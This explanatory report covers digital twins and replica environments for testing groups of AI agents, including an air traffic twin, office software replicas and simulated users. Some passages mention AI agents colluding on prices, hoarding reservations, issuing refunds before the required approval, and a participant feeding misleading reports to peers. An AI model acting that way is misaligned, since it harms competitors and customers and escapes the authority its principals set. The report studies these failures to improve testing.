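# Digital twins for testing the resilience and coordination of multi-agent AI systems

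## What is a digital twin, and why test groups of AI agents in one?

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular real system, such as a single jet engine or a single warehouse. It takes in data from that system and helps people predict its behavior and make decisions about it. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a presentation Michael Grieves gave at the University of Michigan in 2002, and the name to NASA's 2010 work on managing air force vehicles. The practice has since spread from aerospace and manufacturing to energy, weather forecasting and medicine.

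Developers of AI agents have borrowed the idea and the term. An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. It might book travel, order stock or reconfigure a computer network. Its mistakes can cost money, so developers want to test it on a stand-in for its real surroundings first. When several agents will share an environment, the stand-in has to cover all of it, because some failures arise only from how the agents affect one another.

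### A model with a link in both directions

The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a digital twin as a model that imitates the structure, context and behaviour of a natural, engineered or social system, is kept up to date with data from that system, and makes predictions that inform valuable decisions. In principle, an office or a market could have a digital twin, as well as an engine. A two-way link between the system and the model is central to the definition. Data flow from the system into the model, and the model in turn changes what happens to the system, either because software acts on it automatically or because a person reads the forecast and decides. This loop may run in real time, as in the control of a wind farm, or slowly, as when engineers update the model of an aircraft engine after a flight.

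A warehouse that supplies a chain of hardware shops shows how a digital twin differs from similar tools. An ordinary simulation of the warehouse plays out a working day from assumptions about the number of lorries, the number of orders and the speed of picking. It can estimate how a third loading bay would affect the queues. But if the real warehouse doubles its staff, the estimate stays the same until someone updates the assumptions.

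A digital shadow of the warehouse receives live data from the building but sends none back. Each time a worker scans a box off a shelf, the model removes it too, and a manager can see the state of the building on a screen.

The digital twin has the same feed, but its forecasts also lead to changes in the store. If it predicts that paint will run out on Thursday, the software or the manager places an order. When the delivery reaches the shelves, the scanners record the new stock and the model is updated to match.

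A replica environment is a working imitation of a system without the live data feed. For the warehouse, it would be a copy of the ordering system, with a log-in page, a stock list and supplier inboxes, all filled with invented products. An agent can log in and place orders there with the same tools it would use at work. It could not do this in a simulation that only calculates queues. But the replica need not match any particular warehouse, and it does not change when a real one does.

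Engineers disagree about how automatic the return link must be. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorted the literature into models, shadows and twins by their level of integration and found little on true twins. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) illustrates the strict version of this scheme with a car. A design drawing is a model, a dashboard that shows speed and mileage is a shadow, and only an automated flow of data back to the car makes a twin. The National Academies also accept a link that runs through a person. The choice of definition greatly affects how many systems count as twins. Of 149 healthcare studies that claimed to create or evaluate a digital twin, Tudor and colleagues found 18 that met the National Academies' definition. In 17 of these a person carried out the recommendation,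 and only one, a heart model that controls a defibrillator, acted automatically. The looser definition is more useful for testing agents, because testers will normally cut any automatic link back to the original while a test runs, and the results then reach the warehouse only when a person decides to apply them.

People use the term "digital twin" even more loosely outside its definitions. San, Rasheed and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems*, call it an umbrella term and say that some systems called twins are only data dashboards or isolated simulations. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) explains the difference between a shadow and a twin and presents a shadow, but still uses the word "twin".

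Many of the digital twins that companies offer for testing agents and other software are replicas. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* consists of clones of Okta, Jira, Slack and three Google office applications. The company builds them from the published interfaces and from odd cases that it has observed, then compares them with the live services until it finds no more differences. This is a serious check on the clones' behaviour, but they do not follow the state of any particular customer's accounts. Salesforce's *Introducing eVerse* uses the label "Digital Twin" for a training ground that holds only synthetic customer data. Salesforce reports that 90% of domain experts rated the data realistic or very realistic, but this does not show whether an agent's results there would carry over to a given firm. Replicas still have advantages. StrongDM can run thousands of scenarios an hour and repeat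 each one exactly, and synthetic data does not expose real customers' information. But buyers should not expect a replica to forecast what will happen in their own company.

### How groups of agents fail

Most agents that these products serve are language-model agents. A language-model agent combines a large language model, which produces text, with software that turns the text into actions and gives the model tools and a memory. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Two or more agents form a multi-agent AI system if their actions affect one another, even if they exchange no messages or have different principals.

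Resilience and coordination both matter when testing such a system. Resilience is how well the system keeps working during a disturbance and how fast it recovers. Coordination is how well the agents fit their actions together to reach an outcome that none could reach alone. A group can be strong in one and weak in the other. For example, agents that route every purchase through a single supplier may work together well but have no way to keep buying if a fire shuts that supplier down.

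*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether they are meant to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but cannot align their actions. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on US driving rules, which require drivers to pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull to the left. The unspecialised models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the specialised pair failed in 31, even though each model was following a workable convention.

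Conflict, in their broad sense, covers any outcome among agents with partly different goals in which one of them could do better without any of the others doing worse. In their hypothetical example, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If many assistants do this, the restaurants fill up with reservations that won't be used.

Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. After German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing sellers. Researchers attribute the increase to the algorithms adapting towards collusion. Those algorithms were much simpler than today's language-model agents.

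Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents become better at communicating and at reasoning about others. But conflict and collusion may get worse with capability, because they come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents pursue more effectively.

### Why testing each agent alone falls short

A test of one agent fixes the inputs and records the response. In a group, each agent's output becomes part of the others' input, so their interactions determine which situations arise. Testing the agents one by one can accurately measure each response without showing which responses will matter in the group.

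In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had populations of language-model agents make decisions about alerts, and added a committed minority that argued for one decision throughout. Alerts that an isolated agent judged almost identically produced sharply different outcomes in the group. Letting the agents see one another's reasoning weakened the minority's influence but did not reliably stop it. Predicting group behaviour required data from groups, and a model that the researchers calibrated on such data also predicted how populations of 24 and 48 agents responded to attack.

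Group size also affects how agents behave. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), successful strategies spread by imitation. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate and welfare collapsed in all three games. In groups of 4, cooperation survived better and welfare was much higher in two of the games. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) also reports that the strength and form of a group's bias change with its size, though not in proportion to it. A trial with four agents is therefore weak evidence of how sixty would behave. All of these findings come from games and simulations among language models, not from agents working in a real organisation.

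Testing agents individually is still useful. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every group inherits the faults of its members. In one hypothetical case, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K, and the agents after it buy materials, rearrange the factory and book lorries based on that figure. A test of chart reading might have caught the error. The paper also notes that groups can be more reliable than their members, for instance when agents vote and outnumber the one that is wrong.

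### Ten sensible buyers and one price cut

Voting helps when agents' errors are independent, which is not the case when the agents run on the same model and read the same signal. The following figures are invented, but the mechanism is ordinary.

Ten hardware shops each use an agent to buy 100 crates of screws a week. Two suppliers, North and South, can each ship 600 crates a week, so total capacity is 1,200 crates and demand is 1,000. Five shops buy from each supplier at €10 a crate. Every agent orders from whichever supplier is cheaper that week, a rule most purchasing managers would approve.

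North cuts its price to €9.50. A tester tests the agent of one of South's customers while the other nine shops behave as before. The agent switches to North, which now has orders for exactly 600 crates and ships them all. The shop saves €50, so the agent passes the test.

With all ten agents running, North receives orders for 1,000 crates but can ship only 600, so each shop gets 60. South ships nothing. The next week, North raises its price to €12 because of the high demand. Each agent is now 40 crates short, so it orders 140 from South, which can also ship only 600 a week. Over the two weeks, the shops needed 2,000 crates and the suppliers could have shipped 2,400. The shops received only 1,200, even though every agent read the prices correctly and followed its rule.

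Splitting the order evenly when the two prices are close avoids the shortage. After the price cut, each supplier receives orders for 500 crates, and every shop gets what it needs. But this rule saves only €25 in the single-agent test, so a tester who ranks the rules by that test will choose the one that causes the shortage. If the ten shops belong to one chain, the shortage is miscoordination. If they have rival owners, it is conflict, since all of them would have preferred steady deliveries.

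Experiments suggest that language-model agents do move together in this way. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) gave players a daily forecast in a congestion game, where a road's value depends on how many others choose it. Agents built on the same model interpreted the forecast the same way and chose the same road, while people took the road the agents left emptier.

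Agents in a supply chain also have to deal with delay. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents into the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each place one order a week with the stage above. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks. The best configuration cut total costs by up to 80% compared with student teams, but costs could vary widely between runs. Over 30 runs with identical customer demand, one model, Qwen-3 4B, had a mean cost of 1,585 and a worst run of 2,847.

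To find where the instability came from, Long and colleagues compared the same week's order across runs. They divided the variance of one stage's order by the variance at the stage below; a ratio above one means the chain amplifies inconsistency. In week 15 the retailer's orders hardly varied from run to run, so inspecting its agent alone would have revealed almost nothing wrong, but the distributor's and factory's orders varied widely. The spread also grew from week to week.

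Taking a majority vote over 10 or even 100 answers for each decision did not stabilize the chain. A hard budget on orders helped more, cutting costs by 25% to 41% for three of the models but by only 3% for Qwen-3 4B, which was already the strongest. The largest gains came from training the agents on the cost of the whole chain, which a single-agent test does not include.

People produce the same swings. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that teams of identical language-model agents reproduce the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow up a supply chain, with lower variance than human players show, and that sharing information reduced the effect. Both studies compare the agents with human players of the same kind of game, not with records from a working supply chain.

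### What a test environment has to do

A test environment, whether twin, replica or simulation, has to imitate the features of the system that decide the outcome. For the ten shops, these are the suppliers' capacities, the way prices respond to orders, and the other nine agents. A test without capacity limits would miss the rule's failure, but the test doesn't need to include forklift trucks. The National Academies ask that a twin be "fit for purpose" in this sense, with a level of detail that suits the decision at hand and the computing budget.

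A digital twin has to keep the agents from affecting real systems. An order that reaches a real supplier is a real order, even if the tester meant it as a test, and an agent that can send messages or run code has many ways to reach one. This requirement makes it harder to imitate the real system, because working connections to other systems are part of what makes a twin convincing.

The results of tests in a twin also have to hold outside it. Reid and colleagues ask whether an agent that is greedy in a stylised two-player game will also be greedy in a complex negotiation over real resources, and whether scores before deployment predict outcomes afterwards. Few builders of twins have taken even the first steps towards checking this. Only two of Tudor and colleagues' 149 studies explicitly mentioned verification, validation and the measurement of uncertainty as a set of tasks. Hammond and colleagues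 call for studies of how well multi-agent tests match real deployments. For the purchasing agents, such a study would compare the shortages that the test predicted with those in the shops' delivery records.

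## How is a digital twin of a physical system built for testing AI agents?

One of the best-documented digital twins for testing AI agents models the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control, built it with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter through Project Bluebird. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the system from its data feeds to its scoring.

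The twin covers en route traffic, meaning aircraft that have left one airport's approaches and not yet entered another's. A controller follows them on radar and radios instructions to the pilots. Any two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Project Bluebird develops agents that might one day advise controllers or do part of their job, and nobody would let an untried agent direct real flights. Its published trials test one agent at a time, and trials with several agents in several sectors are still a goal. But the twin's design already determines how much one agent's decisions can affect anyone else in a test.

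### From radar records to a usable history

The digital twin draws on more than 20 million flights recorded since 2016. A tracking system called ARTAS combines data from several kinds of radar with the signals that aircraft broadcast, and gives each aircraft's position, altitude, heading and speed about every 6 seconds. An airliner at 450 knots travels three quarters of a nautical mile between updates. NATS's control system supplies flight plans, timestamped controller instructions, and agreements between controllers of neighbouring areas. Official charts supply the boundaries and waypoints in force on each date, so a replay of a past day uses the airspace as it was then.

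Radar tracks are of little use without the instructions given to the aircraft. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) explain in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* that a track gives a prediction its starting point and a record to compare it with, while the instructions account for changes of course.

The records also contain errors that would distort a test. Commonly, the control system logs a "descend when ready" instruction as "descend now", so a simulated aircraft would start down at once where the real pilot waited. Nobody can listen to the radio traffic of millions of flights, so the team uses radar to measure how long each pilot waited and relabels the instruction. Another error is two aircraft logged under one callsign, which makes them look like a single aircraft moving at an impossible speed. The team has to separate the two tracks before filtering out impossible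 speeds, or the filter would delete good data.

The project also has a live feed. Karp and Iannotta report in *Aerospace America* that the data leave the operations room through a one-way link to a sandbox on commercial cloud servers. The live version is therefore a digital shadow by the strict definition, and it is a twin by the National Academies' definition only if people act on its forecasts. NATS planned a 2026 trial in which an agent would direct digital copies of live flights while human controllers directed the real ones. Keane and colleagues still listed the trial as an aim in January 2026.

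### Sectors, aircraft and a simulated pilot

The twin contains all 32 base sectors of the London airspace, each a block of sky with its own floor and ceiling. Controllers merge sectors to balance the workload, so between 5 and 15 groups are usually open at once, each normally under one tactical controller. One sector, London Middle, covers altitudes from about 21,500 to 30,500 feet over the busy region around the capital's airports. Most of its traffic is climbing or descending, according to *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026). This makes it a demanding place to test an agent, because a climbing aircraft passes through levels that others are using, while two aircraft cruising 1,000 feet apart stay safe without further instructions.

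The open-source core of Project Bluebird's digital twin, *bluebird_dt*, represents each aircraft by its position, altitude, heading and airspeed, along with its callsign, flight plan, current instructions and the sector responsible for it. The software advances the simulation in steps of typically 6 seconds. At each step, an agent receives the state of the airspace and can return instructions.

Pepper and colleagues list eleven types of instruction an agent can give. It can send an aircraft straight to a waypoint, set or change its heading, order a climb or descent, adjust its speed or climb rate, and transfer it to the next controller's radio frequency. For descents, the agent can also name a waypoint by which the aircraft must be level. Keane and colleagues report that the twin does not support holding patterns, in which aircraft fly loops to wait, or conditional instructions, such as a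 change of speed 12 miles before a waypoint. It also treats "this speed or greater" as "exactly this speed".

The lack of holding patterns matters for tests of resilience because controllers use them when the airspace ahead cannot accept more traffic. Without them, agents might cope worse with a closed sector in a test than they would in a real control room.

A simple program stands in for the pilot. It responds to each instruction after a realistic delay, and testers can set it to misinterpret one. Without it, every instruction would take effect perfectly and at once, and an agent could succeed with plans that leave no margin for delay or error.

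### Physical equations with learned parameters

An agent under test will give instructions that no controller gave on the recorded day. The twin therefore needs a model that can work out how an aircraft would respond to them. Its basis is the Base of Aircraft Data, or BADA, a performance model from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol. BADA treats a climb as an energy budget:

(T − D) × V = m × (g × dh/dt + V × dV/dt)

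On the left, thrust T minus drag D, multiplied by the airspeed V, gives the surplus power. On the right, an aircraft of mass m uses that power to gain height h against gravity g, or to gain speed. A 65-tonne airliner flying at a constant 200 metres per second with 30 kilonewtons more thrust than drag climbs at 9.4 metres per second, or about 1,850 feet per minute. A 72-tonne aircraft with the same surplus climbs at about 1,670 feet per minute and takes 35 seconds longer to gain 10,000 feet. Controllers usually don't know an aircraft's mass, because airlines treat it as commercially sensitive.

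BADA uses one set of typical values for each aircraft type, so it predicts the same climb for a light flight as for a heavy one. *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* (Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas, 2026) compared its prediction with 50 real climbs by Boeing 737-800s. BADA predicted a climb of 499 seconds. The real times to reach 30,000 feet had a standard deviation of 55.5 seconds. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers about 7 nautical miles in 55.5 seconds, which is more than the minimum separation.

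The twin keeps the equations but replaces the typical values with values learned from past flights. *Learning Generative Models for Climbing Aircraft from Radar Data* (Pepper and Thomas, 2023) does this for climbs, using data from 707,236 flights. Radar shows how fast an aircraft climbed, but many combinations of mass, airspeed and thrust could explain the same climb, so the method sets mass and airspeed to their typical values and solves the equation for thrust at each altitude. The result is the thrust that a typical aircraft would have needed to climb as this one did. It differs from the engines' real thrust because it includes the effect of any error in the assumed mass and airspeed.

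Each flight now has a curve of thrust against altitude. The next step reduces the curve to a few numbers:

T(h) = μ(h) + w₁φ₁(h) + w₂φ₂(h) + …

Here μ is the average curve for the aircraft type. Each φ is a common way flights depart from that average, such as more thrust near the top of the climb, and each weight w measures how strongly one flight departs in that way. Two to four weights are typically enough. Pepper and Thomas then fit a normal distribution to the weights of all flights by one aircraft type. To make a new climb, the program draws a set of weights from this distribution, rebuilds the thrust curve and uses it in the energy equation. The full twin applies the same idea to drag, airspeed and descents, and the team has compared the generated flights with recordings it had held back.

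Hodgkin and colleagues give two reasons for including physics in the model. First, a physical model can take a controller's instruction as an input. Models that learn only to continue a track can work near airports, where aircraft follow fixed procedures, but en route aircraft act on controllers' instructions, so a prediction often has to include a turn or climb that has not started yet. Second, a physical model excludes impossible flights. Random draws still produce some odd ones, and the researchers discard any climb slower than the legal minimum of 500 feet per minute.

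The original method draws each aircraft's performance without regard to the weather or the airline, a weakness that particularly affects tests of groups. Hot air can slow every climb in a sector on the same afternoon. Independent draws will rarely produce this, so a test would understate how often controllers have to deal with many slow climbers at once. The newer model by Hodgkin and colleagues, which they intend for an airspace twin, makes the draws depend on the weather, the airline and other features of the flight.

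### Why the agent gets the forecast but not the true wind

Pepper and colleagues use random draws to vary the flights when they train and test agents, although the twin also has a mode that runs every flight along its most likely path. They say that learning agents that practise without noise tend to memorise the exact trajectories and then do badly in real traffic, and that a safety test has to include slow climbs and late responses that are unlikely but possible.

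Robotics researchers use a similar remedy. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, describe how OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand on objects of varying size, mass and friction, and the skill then transferred to a physical hand. The airspace twin instead takes its variation from recorded flights, so common and rare cases should appear in roughly the proportions that controllers see.

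Wind is uncertain in a different way, because the agent receives information about it that is partly wrong. Agents can look up a wind forecast, but the aircraft fly in a separate "true" wind that the agents never see. For a past day, the forecast is the one the Met Office issued at three-hour intervals, which gave controllers the same information at the time. The true wind comes from an hourly reconstruction that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts made afterwards from observations. Testers can also invent the forecast or the true wind.

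Suppose the forecast gives a tailwind of 40 knots and the true one is 20. After 15 minutes, an aircraft is 5 nautical miles behind its expected position, which equals the minimum separation. An agent with access to the true wind could plan for two aircraft to pass just over 5 nautical miles apart and keep them separated in most runs. In real airspace, the same plan would eventually bring them too close.

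The motion model can give an agent a similar advantage. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called Mallard that checks its plans by simulating them forward with the twin's own probabilistic models. Mallard cannot predict which aircraft will climb slowly in a test, but it has the right probabilities because the test draws from the same models. Real aircraft will not match those probabilities exactly. A stricter test would run the agent against a different model from the one it plans with, such as one fitted to another year's flights.

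### Recorded traffic around a simulated sector

Simulating the whole airspace would require a competent controller, human or artificial, for every open sector, so the twin combines simulation with replay. A tester marks one or more sectors as simulated, and aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded or live tracks. Once a flight comes under the control of a simulated sector, the motion model determines its path until it leaves the airspace.

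Replaying recorded traffic works well for testing one agent in one sector. The agent receives a real mix of flights, with real delays and bunching, and every aircraft it instructs responds. But replayed aircraft do not react to anything the agent does.

In an invented example, flight A climbs out of London Middle on the recorded day and crosses a waypoint in the next sector two minutes ahead of flight B, at the same level. At 450 knots that is 15 nautical miles, three times the minimum separation. In the test, the agent sends A the long way round another aircraft, which delays A by two minutes and puts it on course to reach the waypoint at the same time as B. A real controller would see this coming and turn one of them, but in the twin B continues along its recorded track and the two aircraft meet.

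Counting every loss of separation in the airspace penalises the agent for losses that a human controller in the neighbouring sector would have prevented, while counting only those inside London Middle leaves out the extra work the agent makes for that sector. Neither count measures how well the two sectors would have worked together.

Replaying recorded traffic also removes feedback between sectors. When controllers in a real sector fall behind, neighbouring sectors can slow the traffic they send or agree on different flight levels, which may overload those neighbours in turn. Recorded traffic keeps arriving in the order that human controllers originally arranged, however badly the agent performs. The test of a single purchasing agent with the other nine shops held fixed had the same flaw. These effects follow from the twin's design, and Pepper and colleagues do not estimate their size.

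The alternative is a reactive simulation, in which the neighbouring sectors respond. The twin can simulate several sectors at once, and people can also control the sectors next to an agent's. Karp and Iannotta describe a trial in which an agent directed historic traffic in London Middle while human controllers directed historic traffic in the sector above. The controllers could respond to whatever the agent sent up to them, and they told the developers where the twin looked wrong.

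Neighbouring sectors that react to the simulated one may be no more faithful than recorded ones. People can run them, but people are expensive and work only in real time. If agents run them, the result depends on how good those agents are, and copies of one agent may all make the same mistake. A recording at least shows what happened on one real day. A tester can limit the error from replaying it by checking how far each flight has deviated from its recording when it leaves the simulated sector. A difference of a few seconds will rarely change what the next controller would do, but a difference of minutes can make the replayed surroundings meaningless.

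### Handovers between sectors

Air traffic controllers make agreements, called coordinations, that state the level, point and estimated time at which a flight will pass from one sector to the next. In the twin, fixed rules can set these agreements, or controllers can negotiate them during the run. Control of the flight passes to the next sector when an instruction, or an event in the recorded data, moves the flight to that sector's radio frequency. A test with an agent in each sector could therefore measure coordination directly, by checking which agreements the agents reach and whether they keep them.

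The published trials use only part of this. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on exercises from NATS's basic course for trainee controllers. All the agreements were fixed in advance, and settling a conflict with a neighbouring sector was out of scope. In January 2025 the rule-based agent, Hawk, missed its agreed exit levels three times over two exercises, and one miss affected two sectors above. By August, after changes to its rules, every aircraft reached its level. This is good evidence that a single agent can learn to keep agreements, but the trials did not test whether two agents can make sensible ones.

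Other work in the twin has the same limit. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) trains one central controller to give all the instructions in scenes with one or two aircraft. *Bluebird Gymnasium*, Project Bluebird's open-source interface for learning agents, does support scenarios with several agents, in five simplified or fictional sectors.

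### Speed, records and examiners

Learning agents need many thousands of hours of practice, so the twin has to run faster than real time. It runs the whole London airspace at about 10 times real speed, so 10,000 hours of practice take six weeks. The same practice takes eight days for a single sector, which runs at 50 times real speed, and two days for the simplest scenes, which run at up to 200 times. Developers can run copies in parallel to finish sooner, but they still pay for the computing. Scenes with the fewest aircraft and no neighbours cost the least, so developers have a financial reason to avoid the situations in which coordination matters.

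Running a simulation fast can also hide slow agents. In the learning interface, the simulated clock advances only when the agent has returned its action, however long that takes. The project's server software, *The REST API for BluebirdATC*, can instead advance the simulation at regular intervals while agents connect to it. This difference matters in practice. According to an article from CANSO, the trade body for air navigation providers, the Bluebird agents failed their first assessment, and the team decided to improve one agent's code so that it would run more smoothly in real time, rather than redesign it.

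The twin logs every state of the system, so testers can replay a run and trace a failure to the instruction that caused it. The software also generates scenarios from a stored random seed, so a tester can give two agents the same traffic and weather.

The software does some of the scoring automatically by counting losses of separation, estimating fuel burn, and checking whether flights met their agreed exit conditions. Qualified controllers do the rest by watching the agent on a copy of an operational radar display. They can also take over an aircraft or look at any plans the agent supplies.

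In the assessments by Carvell and colleagues, an instructor watched each agent for three half-hour runs and graded it on safety, controlling, planning and coordination, and a separate assessor gave the final marks. By August 2025, the agent Hawk was rated satisfactory on everything except safety. No two aircraft had come too close in its runs, so a count of violations would have given it full marks. But the assessor noted six cases in which Hawk had not ensured separation, meaning that its plan would keep aircraft apart only if the pilots and weather did what was expected.

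To check whether such judgements are consistent, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some performed by agents and some by human trainees. Their agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect, and was about as high for agents as for trainees. But the course examines one controller at a time, so it offers little guidance on grading a group.

### The components of a twin for testing agents

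Most parts of the airspace twin have counterparts in other fields. The table applies them to the ten hardware shops from the earlier example.

| Component | In a twin of the ten shops |
|---|---|
| Cleaned records of the real system | Past orders, prices and deliveries, without duplicates |
| A representation of places, objects and limits | Shops, stock and each supplier's weekly capacity |
| A fixed set of actions | Place, change or cancel an order |
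| Stand-ins that carry out the actions | A simulated supplier that sometimes ships late |
| A model of change, with realistic variation | How prices respond to orders, and how long lorries take |
| A limit on what agents can see | Current prices, but not the other shops' orders |
| A boundary between simulation and replay | Simulated suppliers and agents, replayed customers |
| Rules for dealings between agents | Whether shops may share or resell crates |
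| An adjustable clock | Fast for training, real time for the final tests |
| Logs and repeatable random draws | The same late lorry for every version of an agent |
| Automatic scores and expert judgement | Shortages and costs, plus a purchasing manager's review |

For groups of agents, the most important choice is which parts of the system to simulate and which to replay from records. A tester can safely replay anything the agents would not affect during the test. This includes the weather and, at least for a week or two, the behavior of the shops' customers, who don't care which supplier the screws came from. The suppliers need to be simulated, because replaying their recorded prices would leave out any price rise caused by the agents' own orders.

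### A separate twin for every electric vehicle

NATS can build one central twin because it runs the airspace and holds the data. A power grid has many owners, who may refuse to share their data. Hua's doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, *Cooperation and Coordination in Decentralised Digital Twin Networks* (2025), proposes a design for that situation and applies it to electric vehicles that can feed battery power back into the grid.

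Each vehicle has its own twin and its own agent. The twins send one another what Hua calls decision information, such as predictions and intended actions, and keep the raw data private. For example, a twin might share that its vehicle will supply power at six o'clock without revealing where the owner has been driving. Each twin compares the others' past predictions with what happened and gives less weight to twins that were often wrong. During training, the learning algorithm combines the shared information into a simulation of the whole group and uses it to evaluate each agent's actions. Hua reports results comparable to those of centralised methods that had access to the private data.

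The agents in Hua's network respond to one another throughout, so the experiments also measure their coordination. But the vehicles and the grid are simulated, and the results are not a forecast for any particular town's grid. The airspace twin has years of records from one real system, but most of the traffic around an agent cannot respond to it.

Project Bluebird uses its twin to test agents before anyone relies on them, while Hua's twins would keep working alongside the agents after deployment. An independent tester who adopted Hua's design would have to be careful, because its model of the group comes from what the participants report about themselves. The comparison with past outcomes can catch a twin whose predictions are regularly wrong, but it would not catch an owner who reports accurately for months and then misleads the others when the grid is short of power.

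## How are workplaces, networks and markets imitated for language-model agents?

The airspace twin is based on the physics of flight, but there are no equivalent equations for an office. When an agent refunds a customer, the outcome depends on the payment software, the company's refund rules and the people who request or approve the refund.

Testers can imitate software very closely because code defines how a program behaves. They can install the real program on a spare machine, or write a substitute that accepts the same requests and returns the same replies. Rules are harder to imitate because staff ignore some and interpret others. People are the hardest. The airspace twin can replay recorded flights around a simulated sector, but a language-model agent can write anything to anyone, and recordings don't show how people would have answered questions nobody asked them.

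Most of these environments imitate a type of place, such as an office or a market, not a specific one, so they are replicas or simulations rather than digital twins.

### Office software that returns to its starting state

Virtue AI, a security company, sells a test environment called Agent ForgingGround. According to Help Net Security's *Virtue AI brings continuous stress testing to enterprise AI agents*, it contains imitations of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack, PayPal and Salesforce. Each imitation has both the screens a person would click through and the interface an agent calls directly. An agent could receive an invoice, pay it and file it without touching a real account. The article repeats the company's announcement and gives no measurements of how closely the imitations match the originals.

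Like StrongDM's clones, a rebuilt service copies commands and screens but not a particular firm's data, such as duplicate customer records, half-finished documents and spreadsheets known to contain errors.

The replica stores its emails, balances and customer records in databases. Before each run, the tester loads the same saved copy, so every version of an agent starts with the same unread messages. After the run, the tester compares the databases with what they should contain. Virtue AI's product works this way, with repeatable scenarios and outcomes that testers check against the state of the environment. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists three research benchmarks that also give agents interconnected business records to change: CRMArena, TheAgentCompany and STATE-Bench.

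For a group of agents, the tester also has to reset the agents' own memories. Otherwise, one agent may recall the answer from the last run and pass it to the others. Even a complete reset does not make two runs identical, because language models vary their answers and the timing of requests can differ. If two agents request the last crate of screws, for example, the result depends on whose request arrives first.

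Checking the final state is easy and gives a result that few would dispute, but it can miss problems in the steps the agent took. Suppose a customer asks for a €40 refund on a faulty drill, and company rules require a manager's approval before any refund above €30. The check passes if the records show one €40 refund, an approval and a closed complaint. An agent that pays first and asks for approval afterwards leaves the same records as one that follows the rule.

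Wang and colleagues give the similar case of an agent that books a trip to the right destination without the required approval. They recommend keeping an ordered record of every event and reporting several judgements separately, including whether the agent had the authority to act, whether it met its obligations, and how much human supervision it needed. An average could hide a serious breach behind good results elsewhere. Their travel and factory cases are designs for experiments that they have not run with real agents.

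### When a language model plays the customer or the tool

The refund test needs someone or something to play the customer and the manager. Wang and colleagues describe four options: a real person, a replay of decisions a person once made, a program that follows fixed rules, or a language model that improvises. Fixed rules are enough for a manager who approves every refund below €100 after ten minutes. A customer who explains a problem in his own words, changes his mind and loses his receipt needs a person or a model, and few testers can afford a person for every run. τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, uses a language model as the customer. Its successor, τ²-Bench, also lets the simulated customer act on the shared environment.

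Wang and colleagues warn that a simulated user who always cooperates makes an agent look more reliable than it is, while a hostile or over-literal one makes it look worse. Earlier studies they cite found systematic differences between simulated and real users. Wang and colleagues ask testers to record the simulated user's model, instructions and memory, and either to check it against evidence from people or to show how the conclusions change with a different simulated user. If agent A beats agent B with one simulated customer but loses with another, the ranking depends on the choice of simulated customer.

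Using the same model for the agent and the simulated customer adds another risk. The two may phrase things alike and fill in missing information the same way, so they understand each other better than two strangers would. This would inflate results, especially in tests of coordination.

Wang and colleagues also ask testers to decide in advance which agents are under test. The same messages can be judged differently depending on that choice. If the agents of the ten hardware shops and their supplier belong to one system, a misunderstanding between a shop and the supplier counts as that system's failure. If the supplier is an independent firm, its confusing reply is part of the test environment, and the shops' agents should cope with it.

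A language model can also simulate a tool, and OpenAI has built tool simulators that work this way. The model reads the description of a service, such as one that checks stock, and writes a reply that the service might have given, so the tester doesn't have to rebuild the service. But the model is predicting plausible text and has no stock list to consult unless the tester supplies one. It may report 40 crates at noon and 400 an hour later, although nobody has delivered any. Two agents that ask at the same moment may get different numbers and place conflicting orders, and the tester may then record a coordination failure that the simulator caused. A safer design keeps the quantities in a database and uses the model only to word the reply.

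### A company network with nobody defending it

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI systems practise attack and defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported in December 2026 on a range called Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range is a closer imitation than the office replicas because it runs actual Windows systems and security products on virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer that exists only as software, so a tester can save its exact state and restore it before the next run.

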